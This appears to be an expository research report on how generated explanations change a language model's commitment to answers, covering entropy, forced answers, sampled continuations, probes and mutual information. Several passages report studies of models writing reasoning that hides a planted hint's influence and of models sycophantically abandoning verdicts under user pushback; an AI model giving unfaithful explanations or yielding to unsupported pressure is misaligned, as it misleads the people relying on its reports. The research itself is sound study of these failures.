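# Whether generated explanations change how committed a language model is to its answer

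## What it means for a model to be committed to an answer

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, continues text one small piece at a time. Many models answer hard questions better if they first write out some working, which researchers call chain of thought. After writing it, a model usually also gives its answer a higher probability than it would have given without the working. Researchers disagree about what this rise means. The model may have worked something out, or it may have favoured the same answer all along and merely added words to it. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires a measurable definition of "committed to an answer".

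In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) asked a language model which of these is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction: a) stridor, b) bradycardia (a slow heartbeat), c) severe wheeze, or d) rash. One prompt asked for only the letter, and the other asked for at least three steps of reasoning and then the letter. The model correctly picked b both times. Its reasoning contradicted that answer by listing all four options as symptoms, including bradycardia. Even so, the probability of b was about ten percentage points higher than it had been without the reasoning.

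The two runs would get the same score for accuracy, but the model spread its probability over the four letters differently. In an invented example, the direct prompt gives b 0.4, d 0.3, a 0.2 and c 0.1, while after an explanation b has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The model answers b both times, but sampling from these probabilities would produce a different letter 60% of the time with the direct prompt and 3% of the time after the explanation.

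### From the next token to an answer distribution

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, called its context, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a multiple-choice question, one can stop where the answer letter is due and read off the probabilities of a, b, c and d. These don't quite add up to one, because other tokens also have some probability, so one divides each by the sum of the four. The result is called the answer distribution, which is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible final answers, given its context.

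Answers longer than a letter need a bit more care. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, fix a list of wordings for each answer. They multiply the token probabilities within each wording, add up the wordings that express the same answer, and divide by the total over all answers. The outcome depends on the list. A long wording also tends to collect less probability than a short one, since every extra token multiplies in another factor below one. (Researchers can also estimate the distribution by sampling many answers and counting, or ask the model to state a number.)

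The direct prompt yields p(y | x), the probability of each answer y given the question x. The reasoning prompt first produces an explanation z from p(z | x), and then an answer from p(y | x, z). The explanation adds no facts from outside the model, but it is now input, just as the question is. This can help because an intermediate result, once written down, is available to every later step. The explanation can also raise the probability of an answer simply because its text favors that answer. Fu and colleagues suggest this second mechanism for the rise they observed, but leave open whether it accounts for all of it. Neither mechanism explains the anaphylaxis example well, since the steps gave as much reason to reject b as to reject any other option.

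To compare distributions, researchers often use Shannon entropy, a number for how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The sum is over the possible answers, and entropy is measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and two bits when four answers are equally likely. For probabilities of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the terms are 0.529, 0.521, 0.464 and 0.332, which add up to about 1.85 bits. For (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the total is about 0.24 bits.

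Entropy in bits is hard to picture, so it helps to raise two to the power of the entropy. The result is the effective number of answers, which is how many equally likely answers would have the same entropy. The first distribution has 2^1.85, or about 3.6, effective answers, so the model has hardly ruled anything out, while the second has about 1.2.

Entropy is the same whether the 0.97 is on the right letter or a wrong one, so an explanation can switch the answer without changing the entropy. Entropy can also differ when the top probability is the same. A model with 0.5 on each of two options has two effective answers, while a model with 0.5 on one option and the rest split evenly over three others has about 3.5. The entropy of the answer also differs from the entropy of the next word, because a model may have many ways to phrase its next sentence and still have only one likely answer. *Revisiting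 the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025) computes entropy over the whole vocabulary at each token and treats low values as confidence.

### Confident, correct, stable, resistant

Low entropy over the answers is confidence in a narrow sense, meaning that nearly all the probability is on one answer at this point in the text. It does not establish that the answer is right, that more reasoning would leave it unchanged, or that the model would keep it after an objection. Those are separate facts, and experiments distinguish them.

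A model can be committed to a wrong answer. In another example from Fu and colleagues, a model reasoned coherently from a false premise about a moral question and gave the wrong option a probability of 94 per cent. Correct reasoning led to probabilities of 99 per cent or more, so the lower figure was somewhat informative, but it was still too high to signal an error. Zhang and colleagues gave a small model 64 problems that asked whether one sum was larger than another, and it got about 84 per cent of them right. In eight of the wrong cases, its preference for the wrong answer settled an average of about 19 tokens before the answer appeared. The settled preference predicted the model's output even though that output was wrong.

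Testing whether an answer is stable under further reasoning requires measuring the model's preference more than once. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) gave competition mathematics problems to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, cut its reasoning short after each sentence and made it answer at once. They often found answers that the model favoured and later dropped, which they call mid-guesses. The model gave these answers an average probability of 0.69. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same model in a small text maze, where each turn ends in a move left, right, up or down. They forced a choice at many points in the reasoning, and the leading move changed six times on average before it stopped changing.

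A high probability for an answer in the middle of a trace (one complete piece of reasoning written before an answer) may be temporary. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this on arithmetic problems by testing both whether the model gives the correct answer if made to answer now and whether it continues to do so at every later checkpoint. One can measure confidence at a single point in the text, but one needs the rest of the trace to know whether it lasted. A detector that works while the model is still writing can therefore only forecast whether the answer will remain stable.

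Resistance to contrary text is a different kind of commitment, because the challenge comes from outside. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice from a fictitious second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy. The more confident Gemma had been at first, the less often it switched. When its first answer was hidden and the opposing advice came from an adviser described as 50 per cent accurate, which is no better than chance, it switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was at least about 0.77.

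Across all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of cases when the experimenters hid its first answer and in 13.1 per cent when they left it visible. The questions and the initial confidence were the same in both conditions. This seems close to decisive evidence that a model's resistance to changing its answer is not the same thing as its confidence in that answer.

Newer models show the same gap. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models, mostly on 240 short moral stories, and drew 21 answers per story to estimate how settled each model's answer was. Then they had a user state the opposite opinion. Answers shifted far more on stories where a model's own draws were split. But even on stories where all 21 draws agreed, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 changed its verdict more often when the user disagreed, by 17.5 percentage points over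 a control without that opinion. Opus 5, also from Anthropic, did not shift at all. Twenty-one matching draws do not prove certainty, since they are compatible with a minority probability as high as 13 per cent, but that is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Huang and Zhang also placed a rationale, written earlier by the same model, in front of its verdict. When nobody objected, the rationale made the model less likely to change its verdict. Under the opposing opinion, it reduced the effect by only about three percentage points on average, and filler of the same length that claimed careful thought but gave no argument produced much of the same reduction. An explanation can apparently stabilize an unchallenged answer yet do little to protect it from a challenge. Nine of the eleven models ran without visible reasoning, so the result may not carry over to a model that reasons anew before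 it replies.

More resistance to changing an answer is not always better. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes a model that drops a correct answer under pushback that offers no evidence from one that drops a wrong answer when given evidence. A single count of changed answers does not distinguish these cases.

In this report, a model is committed to an answer when that answer has a high probability and keeps it through the rest of the trace. The answer may still be wrong, and the model may abandon it at the first objection. Definitions in the literature vary a little. Okcu and colleagues only require that the leading option stop changing, so a move with a probability of 0.35 could count if it remained the leading option. Zhang and colleagues, who work with yes-or-no questions, also require a probability of about 0.88 at the point of commitment.

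Either way, "committed" describes the model's measured behaviour. It does not mean that the model holds a belief or has made up its mind as a person does. Zhang and colleagues measure when a preference among specified continuations becomes stable, and make no claim about what the model believes apart from those continuations.

### Explanations before the answer and after it

An explanation can come before or after the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes both orders. In explain-then-predict, the model draws an explanation z from p(z | x) and then an answer y from p(y | x, z), as above. The explanation can change the answer, but it is surprisingly hard to determine whether it does. In predict-then-explain, the model draws y from p(y | x) and then z from p(z | x, y), so the explanation cannot have changed that answer. It can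 still affect the next answer if the user asks again, because it is then part of the context.

Models also differ in why they write explanations. Chain of thought began as a prompting technique in which the user asks the model to write out its steps. Developers have since used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, to train models that write long reasoning by default. They have also made distilled models by training smaller models on the written reasoning of a stronger one. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared all three types on multiple-choice tasks, chiefly ones where chain of thought was known to help little. The distilled models ended on a different answer from the one they gave without reasoning in 65 per cent of cases. Models trained by reinforcement learning did so in 24 per cent, about the same as the 25 per cent for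 ordinary instruction-tuned models prompted to reason. These were open models of up to 32 billion parameters, well behind today's best, so the percentages may not hold for newer models. But a result for one "reasoning model" clearly can't be assumed to hold for another.

When a model's answer stays the same from start to finish, its explanation may be a post hoc rationalisation, written for an answer the model had already chosen. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, call such an answer pre-committed and treat whether later text can still override it as a separate question. Pre-commitment differs from commitment as defined above because a pre-committed answer may later change.

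Influence is the causal effect of an explanation's text on the answer. An explanation has influence if the answer, or its probability, would have been different had the text been changed or removed.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what determined the answer. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which, as Sun stresses, is only how sensible the explanation looks to a reader. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets four requirements for a faithful explanation: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Completeness alone is hard to achieve, since it means disclosing every critical cause of the answer.

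Some researchers have defined faithfulness as the influence of the written reasoning on the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues give a good reason not to. They added a line to the prompt saying that a Stanford professor favoured a randomly chosen option. In some distilled models, the written reasoning then raised the probability of that option step by step but never acknowledged relying on the professor. The reasoning influenced the answer, but it misrepresented what moved the answer by leaving out the professor's opinion.

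*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two paths from a question to an answer. In one, the question shapes the explanation, which then shapes the answer. In the other, the question shapes the answer directly. The paper rightly treats reduced uncertainty about the answer as only one of several conditions an explanation must meet, because the distribution over answers can narrow for different reasons. The written steps may have computed something new, the model may have copied a conclusion spelled out in the text, or the text may have restated an answer that the question alone had already fixed. Narrowing after an explanation therefore doesn't show whether the explanation caused it, or how.

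## How commitment is measured

To measure commitment, researchers usually cut a finished reasoning trace at some point, keep the question and the reasoning up to the cut, and find out which answer the model is most likely to give from there. Repeating this at many cuts produces a curve that shows when an answer became the most likely one and whether it remained so. After each cut, researchers can either make the model answer at once, which shows the answer it would give at that point, or let it finish reasoning, which shows the answer it will probably reach. The two can differ widely at the same cut, so a claim that a model "committed early" is hard to interpret without knowing which one the researchers measured.

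### Making the model answer now

For multiple-choice questions, researchers can read the forced answer from the probabilities of the option letters. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It added a request for the final choice after the cut, then scaled the probabilities of A, B, C and D to add up to one, as described above. This method needs one short computation per cut and has no sampling noise, but the scaling hides how much probability went to other tokens. Suppose the interrupted model puts 98 per cent of its probability on "Wait", 1.8 per cent on A and 0.2 per cent on the other letters. After scaling, A has 90 per cent. Studies that use this method should therefore also report the letters' total probability before scaling.

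When a question has no lettered options, one can sample an answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) cuts the trace after every step, adds the marker that ends the model's thinking section and the opening words of an answer, and lets the model complete the answer. This gives a sequence of answers, A₀ to Aₙ, where A₀ is the direct answer. A single sample at each cut can't show whether an answer has a probability of 55 or 99 per cent, so some researchers draw several. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) samples five short answers every 30 tokens and records the share that matches the answer after the full trace. That share can take only six values, and its standard error is about 0.22 if the true probability is 0.5. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) drew 100 forced answers after every sentence, which reduces the error to 0.05 at the same probability.

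A high share early in the trace may come from the prompt rather than the reasoning so far, because the whole prompt, including the question, is still in the model's context. Some prompts in *Self-Commitment Latency* included a hint at the answer, and the experimenters deliberately left it in when they forced the model to answer.

The measured commitment point also depends on what the forced answer is compared with. *Drop the Act* (2026) defines it as the first step at which the forced answer is correct. Suppose the correct answer is 18 and the forced answers after five steps are 18, 12, 12, 18 and 18. Under this definition, the model commits at step one, although it then changes its answer twice. If the answer must also stay the same through the last step, the model commits at step four. If the model answers 12 all five times, *Drop the Act* classes the trace as uncommitted, even though the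 answer never changed.

### Letting the model finish

The alternative is to let the model continue from the cut in its usual way, many times over, and count the final answers. This estimates

p_k(a) = the probability that the final answer is a, given the question and the first k tokens of the trace

which averages over all the ways the reasoning might go on. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) measures commitment like this, as the share of continuations that end in the original trace's answer.

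*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) compares forced answers with continued reasoning from the same points, using a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on competition mathematics. At 90 points where the model's forced answer was correct, the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning that claimed an earlier error and presented a wrong answer as correct. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was correct only 32.2 per cent of the time and repeated the planted answer 64.4 per cent of the time. When it continued reasoning from the same points, it finished with the correct answer 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 94.4 per cent without the planted sentence. The model therefore appeared to abandon its answer when forced to respond immediately, even though the planted sentence had almost no effect on the answers it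 reached by continuing. The likely explanation is that an interrupted model repeats the last conclusion in its context, while a model with room to continue checks it.

Forced answers can also show a change too late. Bogdan and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter model how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits (110). In its thirteenth sentence the model set out to convert the number to decimal, and from there its continuations were correct far more often. Forced answers did not show this improvement at that point, because the model had planned the calculation but did not yet have the result. Across ten problems, calculation sentences shifted forced answers most, while planning and backtracking sentences had larger effects on the final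 answers that continuations reached.

A less obvious drawback of sampled continuations is that a fall in their average entropy over a trace is no evidence that the model reasoned well, or at all. Zhou and colleagues prove that an exact forecast of whether the final answer will be correct has no predictable drift. If one could foresee that the forecast was about to rise, it should already have been higher. The same argument applies to the probability of any particular final answer. Suppose that 60 per cent of traces on a question end in 12 and 40 per cent in 18. Before the first word of reasoning, the continuation distribution is (0.6, 0.4), with an entropy of 0.97 bits. By the end of each trace it is close to (1, 0) or (0, 1), with an entropy near zero. The average probability of 12 over many traces is still 0.6, but the average entropy has fallen by almost a full bit. It would fall just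 as far if the model picked an answer at random in its first sentence and then wrote filler. The no-drift result does not apply to forced answers, whose probabilities can drift systematically in either direction.

The continuations also have to be sampled randomly. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so, as Zhang and colleagues show, restarting it anywhere along a greedy trace reproduces the rest of that trace. Every cut, even one before the first word, then gives the same final answer, however undecided the model was. Perfect agreement among greedy continuations is therefore not evidence of early commitment. Greedy forced answers avoid this problem because the added request creates a context that the original trace never had, but they still show only which answer leads, not by how much.

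### Stated confidence and probes

Researchers can also ask the model how sure it is. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of deciding when a model has reasoned enough. In one, the model is shown its reasoning so far and chooses among ten confidence bands, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Reasoning stops if the band is above a threshold. This method doesn't require token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. But the model generates its rating as text, and that rating need not match the probabilities from which it draws its answers.

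In a hard test of these methods, Tan and colleagues had them decide, before any reasoning, whether the model needed to reason. On 500 competition mathematics problems, a rule based on the stated confidence of a 7-billion-parameter model skipped the reasoning 77 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 82.6 per cent, against 93.0 per cent with full reasoning. A rule based on token probabilities in a forced trial answer skipped the reasoning 8 per cent of the time and kept accuracy at 93.2 per cent. Each method had its own threshold, so these results compare complete stopping rules and do not isolate the quality of the underlying signals. Still, the model's stated confidence was evidently high on many problems that it could not solve without reasoning.

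A probe measures commitment from the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes at each token, instead of from its output. Boppana and colleagues recorded activations while models answered multiple-choice questions, then trained a small classifier to predict the model's final letter from the activations over an opening stretch of the trace, of random length. Given a new trace, the probe returns a probability for each option from A to D at every position. It learns how much weight to give each earlier token, which was essential because simple linear probes that used one token at a time performed near chance. When a probe fails, the model may therefore still have a preference that a better-designed probe could detect.

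What a probe measures depends on its training target. Boppana and colleagues trained their probe to predict the answer at the end of the trace, so it estimates something closer to a sampled continuation than to a forced answer. One of the probes that Tan and colleagues tested was trained to predict whether an intermediate answer is correct, which is neither of these. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain enough information to predict the answer, and the model may not use that information the way the probe does.

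### Timing a yes-or-no answer

The most exact definition of commitment time comes from Zhang and colleagues. As described above, they fix a list of wordings for each answer and add up the probabilities of those wordings. In logarithms, the score of a wording y is the sum of its token scores, and the score of an answer a combines all its wordings:

S(y) = Σ log p(next token of y | context and earlier tokens of y)

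S(a) = log Σ exp S(y), summed over the wordings y of a

For a yes-or-no question, a single number then describes the whole distribution:

δ = S(yes) − S(no)

The probability of yes is 1/(1 + e^−δ). If the wordings of yes have a total probability of 0.08 and those of no have 0.01, δ is the natural logarithm of 0.08/0.01, or about 2.1, and the probability of yes is 0.89. When δ is zero, yes and no are equally likely, and when it is negative, no is more likely.

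Zhang and colleagues calculate δ at every token the model writes before its answer appears. *Answer onset* is the first token at which a simple text-matching program can extract the answer. *Commitment time* is the earliest token before onset at which δ favors the model's eventual answer, has an absolute value of at least 2 (a probability of about 0.88), and keeps the same sign until onset. Its absolute value may drop below 2 after commitment. The *lead* is the number of tokens from commitment time to onset. For example, suppose the model's answer, yes, appears at token 40. If δ reaches 3 at token 10, falls to −1 at token 18, then climbs to 2.5 at token 25 and stays positive, commitment time is 25 and the lead is 15.

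The researchers applied this method to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using problems that asked whether the sum of four numbers was even. The model had to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict. Variants changed the wording of the prompt, replaced "yes" and "no" with "affirmative" and "negative", or asked whether one sum was larger than another. The table gives averages in tokens.

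| Task | Answer onset | Lead | Lead if δ must reach 8 | Lead in a stricter rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 43.1 | 17.4 | 13.7 | 3.5 |
| Same, reworded prompt | 53.8 | 19.7 | 15.3 | 4.7 |
| Same, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41.3 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 4.2 |
| Is one sum larger? | 36.6 | 31.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |

The lead was positive in every condition and persisted at a much higher threshold, but its size is less certain. In the even-or-odd tasks the median lead was only 9 or 10 tokens, so a minority of long leads pulled up the average. In the rerun, which used templates that the text-matching program could read more reliably, the average fell to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens. The original template also has the model write "even" or "odd" on the line just before the verdict, which already determines the verdict. A lead of three or four tokens may therefore cover little more than the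 label "Verdict:".

In the comparison task, the model's preference typically settled around the sixth token, when it had barely started on the sums. The verdict began at about token 37, so the average lead was 31 tokens. This early preference seems plausible, because one can often tell at a glance which of two sums is larger, while whether a sum is even depends on the exact digits. The eight early commitments to wrong answers mentioned above also came from this task. In those traces, the preference changed sides an average of 5.5 times before the verdict, compared with 0.7 times for correct answers. Eight cases are too few to say whether the preference generally changes more often before wrong answers.

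Commitment time can only be established in hindsight, but Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict the answer while the model was still writing. A simple rule stops once δ has reached an absolute value of 2 and kept its sign for three tokens. It predicted the eventual answer 51 or 52 per cent of the time on the even-or-odd problems, which is no better than chance, and 95 per cent of the time on the comparison problems. Tuned rules later scored between 90 and 100 per cent on new problems in the rerun, but they also used the model's progress through the template, which is of little use when the length of the reasoning is unpredictable.

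Zhang and colleagues also trained linear probes to estimate δ from the model's activations. Within one template, the estimates correlated with the true δ at about 0.95. For probes trained on the other templates and tested on the reworded prompt, the correlation was only 0.38 to 0.44. When the researchers shifted the activations along one such probe's direction, δ changed by 0.12 on average, compared with a typical margin of 2.6, and no final answer changed. A direction that predicts the answer well under one prompt may therefore predict it poorly under another, and shifting activations along it may have almost no effect on the model's answer.

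### Following every answer at once

The number δ works for two answers. For more, one needs the whole distribution. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, estimate it by sampling 16 full continuations every 16 tokens. The sequence of distributions p₀, p₁, …, p_K is what they call a trajectory, and they summarize it with several measures:

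- *Effective support*, exp(−Σ p_k(a) ln p_k(a)), is the effective number of answers, as defined earlier, at a checkpoint.
- *Switches* are the checkpoints at which the leading answer differs from the one before.
- *Path length*, Σ_k ½ Σ_a |p_{k+1}(a) − p_k(a)|, adds up how much probability moves between answers from each checkpoint to the next.
- *Commitment time* is the first checkpoint from which one answer keeps a probability of at least 0.8 to the end, divided by the length of the trace. It has no value if no answer manages this.

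The definition of commitment time is stricter than that of Zhang and colleagues, because the probability has to stay above the threshold.

Many earlier studies followed only the entropy. An invented example shows what that misses. Two traces on the same question have three possible answers, 12, 18 and 20:

| Checkpoint | Trace A (12, 18, 20) | Trace B (12, 18, 20) | Entropy of each |
|---|---|---|---|
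| 0 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.92 bits |
| 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.92 bits |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.92 bits |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.92 bits |

Both traces end on 12, and both have 1.9 effective answers throughout. In trace A the probabilities never change, so its path length and commitment time are both 0. In trace B the model switches to 18 and then back to 12. Each switch moves 0.7 of the probability, so the path length is 1.4. The commitment time is 1, the end of the trace.

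Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove the general point in the same way, by exchanging two answers. The exchange leaves the entropy curve unchanged, so many different trajectories can have the same curve. A trajectory, however, determines both the entropy curve and the leading answer at the end.

They then measured trajectories for sixteen open models on four sets of mathematics and science questions. Models with similar accuracy often arrived at their answers differently. In some, the correct answer led throughout, while in others it took the lead later. Even when two models had nearly the same entropy curve on the same question, their leading answers could differ. The most accurate combinations of model and task had fewer effective answers than average for the task, fewer switches per step, shorter paths per step and earlier commitment. Six base models committed earlier, on average, after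 instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. A higher sampling temperature, which makes the draws more random, delayed commitment.

The combinations with the shortest reasoning showed the reverse pattern, with more switching and later commitment. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues take this to mean that different goals favour different dynamics. That reading is generous, because the short traces seem to reflect failure to solve the problem more than efficient reasoning. They averaged 56 tokens and 18.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 240 tokens and 78.8 per cent in the accurate group. The sample is also dated, consisting mostly of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with only one distilled reasoning model and traces of at most 600 tokens.

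For every measure, individual traces from the same model on the same task varied more than the averages did across models or tasks. Some of this variation must be sampling noise. An answer must appear in at least 13 of 16 draws to reach 0.8. If its true probability stays at 0.9, it will still fall short at about 7 per cent of checkpoints, and it has roughly an even chance of falling short at least once in ten checkpoints. Each shortfall makes the measured commitment time later. Noise also lengthens the measured path. Two answers that each stay at 0.5 will appear to exchange about 0.14 of the probability per step on average. These errors partly cancel out in comparisons between two models at the same settings, but they make the commitment time of any single trace unreliable.

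### What can distort the numbers

Wording affects the result even when the question and the reasoning stay the same. In their rerun, Zhang and colleagues calculated δ using the bare words "yes" and "no", and also using the complete final line of the template. The two versions correlated at 0.99 or above, but with the reworded prompt they disagreed about the leading answer at 11 per cent of the points tested. Such disagreements are likely when δ is near zero, which is also where one would look for the moment of commitment.

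Measured commitment can also depend on the length of the answer. If an answer has four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its total probability is 0.66. Zhang and colleagues use this total. One of the rules that Tan and colleagues tested takes the geometric mean over the tokens instead, which gives 0.9. Both measures are legitimate, but with a threshold of 0.8, the model would count as committed only under the geometric mean.

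Different answers may also begin with the same token. Some models split numbers into single digits, so 12 and 18 both start with 1. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.9 and then splits evenly between "2" and "8". Scoring only the first token would give 90 per cent confidence, although each answer has a probability of just 45 per cent. The opposite error occurs with 0.5 and 1/2, which are the same answer but start with different tokens. The problem is worse for computer code. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, show two solutions to a programming problem whose first 20 tokens contain only imports and function declarations. They therefore allowed forced answers to be five times as long for code. Adding up the probabilities of an answer's complete wordings avoids these errors, provided that the list of answers is complete.

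Models learn to answer after they finish reasoning, but a forced answer comes in the middle. Many models keep reasoning where the answer should be, which *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) calls reasoning leakage. If the leak is long enough, the experimenter no longer measures what the model would have said when it was interrupted. Nguyen and colleagues look for leaks by searching the answer for words such as "wait" and "hmm". *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* allows only 16 tokens for an intermediate answer and discards replies that resume the calculation. This keeps leaked reasoning out of the measurement, but the model was probably least ready to answer in the discarded cases, so the remaining ones may overstate commitment.

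The exact words used to force an answer may matter less. Zhou and colleagues compared the answers that truncated traces produced with and without forcing text, and the two agreed on correctness 86 per cent of the time. However, 69 per cent of the truncated traces gave no answer without the forcing text, so the comparison covers only the remaining 31 per cent, where the model was presumably ready to answer anyway.

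The spacing of the cuts matters too, since sparse cuts miss brief changes in the answer. Zhou and colleagues counted how many of 240 traces passed through a correct answer but ended on a wrong one. They found five when they checked every 512 or 1,024 tokens and seven when they checked every 256.

Averages over many traces can mislead because the traces have different lengths. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the forced-answer accuracy of unfinished traces fell by 8.3 percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, even though the traces that kept running through that stretch improved by 8.5 points. Traces on easy problems, which the model mostly got right, finished and dropped out of the average, lowering it by 16.8 points. A curve of average confidence against trace length could be distorted in the same way, so it should follow a fixed group of traces.

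Researchers often choose a method based on how much compute it needs. With N continuations every s tokens, a trace of K tokens requires about N(K/s + 1) continuations. At the settings of Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, a 600-token trace needs 624 continuations, or nearly 190,000 tokens if they average 300 tokens each. The total grows with the square of the trace's length, so a 6,000-token trace would take about 18 million. Forced answers take 50 to 70 times less compute, according to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which studied a forecasting model. But answers forced before any reasoning matched that model's most common answer after reasoning on only 67 per cent of questions, so they cannot simply replace it. A trained probe takes almost no compute to run, but it needs access to the model's activations. Zhou and colleagues reduced the compute needed for continuations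 by choosing one point per trace and sampling four continuations from it. This gives a usable average over 379 points, but four continuations provide little information about any one trace.

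## Confidence after one explanation and agreement across many

A model can give one answer a probability of 0.99 after one explanation, then give a different answer to the same question 0.99 after another. Its confidence can therefore be measured in two ways. Confidence after one explanation is the probability of the answer given that text, while agreement across explanations is the share of independently sampled explanations that end in the same answer. Explanations tend to raise the first measure, and they could do so even if they had no connection to the truth.

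In the earlier example, 60 per cent of traces end in 12 and 40 per cent in 18. If, after each trace, the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to that trace's conclusion and 0.01 to the other answer, it will appear nearly certain to someone who reads a single trace, even though its answers would often disagree across a hundred traces.

### Why a trace narrows the answer

Write Q for the question, R for a sampled trace and A for the answer. The overall probability of an answer is its average over traces:

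p(a | q) = Σ p(r | q) p(a | q, r)

For 12 this gives 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598, which leaves 0.402 for 18. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) likewise writes the answer distribution as a sum over reasoning paths. There are too many possible traces to add up, so in practice one samples some and counts their answers. Self-consistency, a common technique, then returns the most frequent answer. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) treats this method as a Monte Carlo estimate of the full distribution, meaning one based on random draws.

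Mutual information measures how strongly the trace determines the answer. It compares the probability of an answer after a trace with its overall probability:

I(A; R | Q) = average of log₂ [ p(a | q, r) / p(a | q) ]

The average runs over questions, traces and answers, as often as the model would produce them. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the average splits into two entropies. The average of −log₂ p(a | q) is H(A | Q), the entropy over all traces. The average of −log₂ p(a | q, r) is H(A | Q, R), the entropy that remains, on average, once a trace is in the context. Therefore

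H(A | Q) = H(A | Q, R) + I(A; R | Q)

Mutual information is never negative, because a mixture of distributions has at least as much entropy as its parts do on average. So the average entropy of the answer after a single trace can't exceed the entropy of the answer distribution averaged over all traces, whatever the traces contain.

In the example, the entropy after either kind of trace is 0.014 + 0.066, or about 0.08 bits. The entropy over all traces, with probabilities of 0.598 and 0.402, is 0.444 + 0.529, or about 0.97 bits. The difference of about 0.89 bits comes from which trace the model writes, so nearly all of its uncertainty is resolved by the time it answers.

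The model described earlier, which picks an answer at random and then writes filler, would produce the same three numbers without having learned anything about the right answer. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) defines the usefulness of a reasoning chain as conditional mutual information, and takes a large drop in entropy as a sign that the chain has narrowed down the correct answer. That interpretation seems too generous, since the random picks would also score 0.89 bits.

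The same algebra applies to the reasoning text. *RAGEN-2* (2026) splits the variety in a model's reasoning into how much it varies within one prompt and how much it depends on the prompt. If training removes the variety within a prompt, the model writes nearly the same trace every time. Knowing which trace it wrote then gives almost no information about the answer, so the answer's entropy over all traces falls to about its entropy after one, whether or not the answer is right.

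### Limits of the identity

The identity holds on average, but a single trace can leave the model less certain. Suppose nine traces in ten give 12 a probability of 0.99, while the other uncovers a difficulty and leaves 12 and 18 at 0.5 each. The entropy of the answer is 0.32 bits over all traces and averages 0.17 bits after one trace, as the identity requires, but it is 1 bit after the trace that uncovers the difficulty.

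A bigger problem is that most experiments use a different baseline from H(A | Q). H(A | Q) is the entropy of the mixture over traces, but most experiments compare the answer after a trace with the direct answer, which the model gives without any explanation. These two distributions need not match. In the 60/40 example, the direct answer might be 12 with a probability of 0.95, which is 0.29 bits. Each trace would then narrow the distribution to 0.08 bits, even though the mixture over traces would be wider than the direct answer, at 0.97 bits. The direct answer could also be 20, which no trace reaches. The identity therefore doesn't predict or explain how much confidence rises from the direct answer to the answer after a trace.

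*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests a rule related to the no-drift result above, that the average belief after reasoning should equal the belief before it. A judge model scored the belief that a model expressed at the start and end of its reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line that uses the starting belief to predict how much the belief changes. Under the rule, the slope should be zero. With a slope of 0.1, two questions that start 0.5 apart would end 0.55 apart on average, so high beliefs rise relative to low ones.

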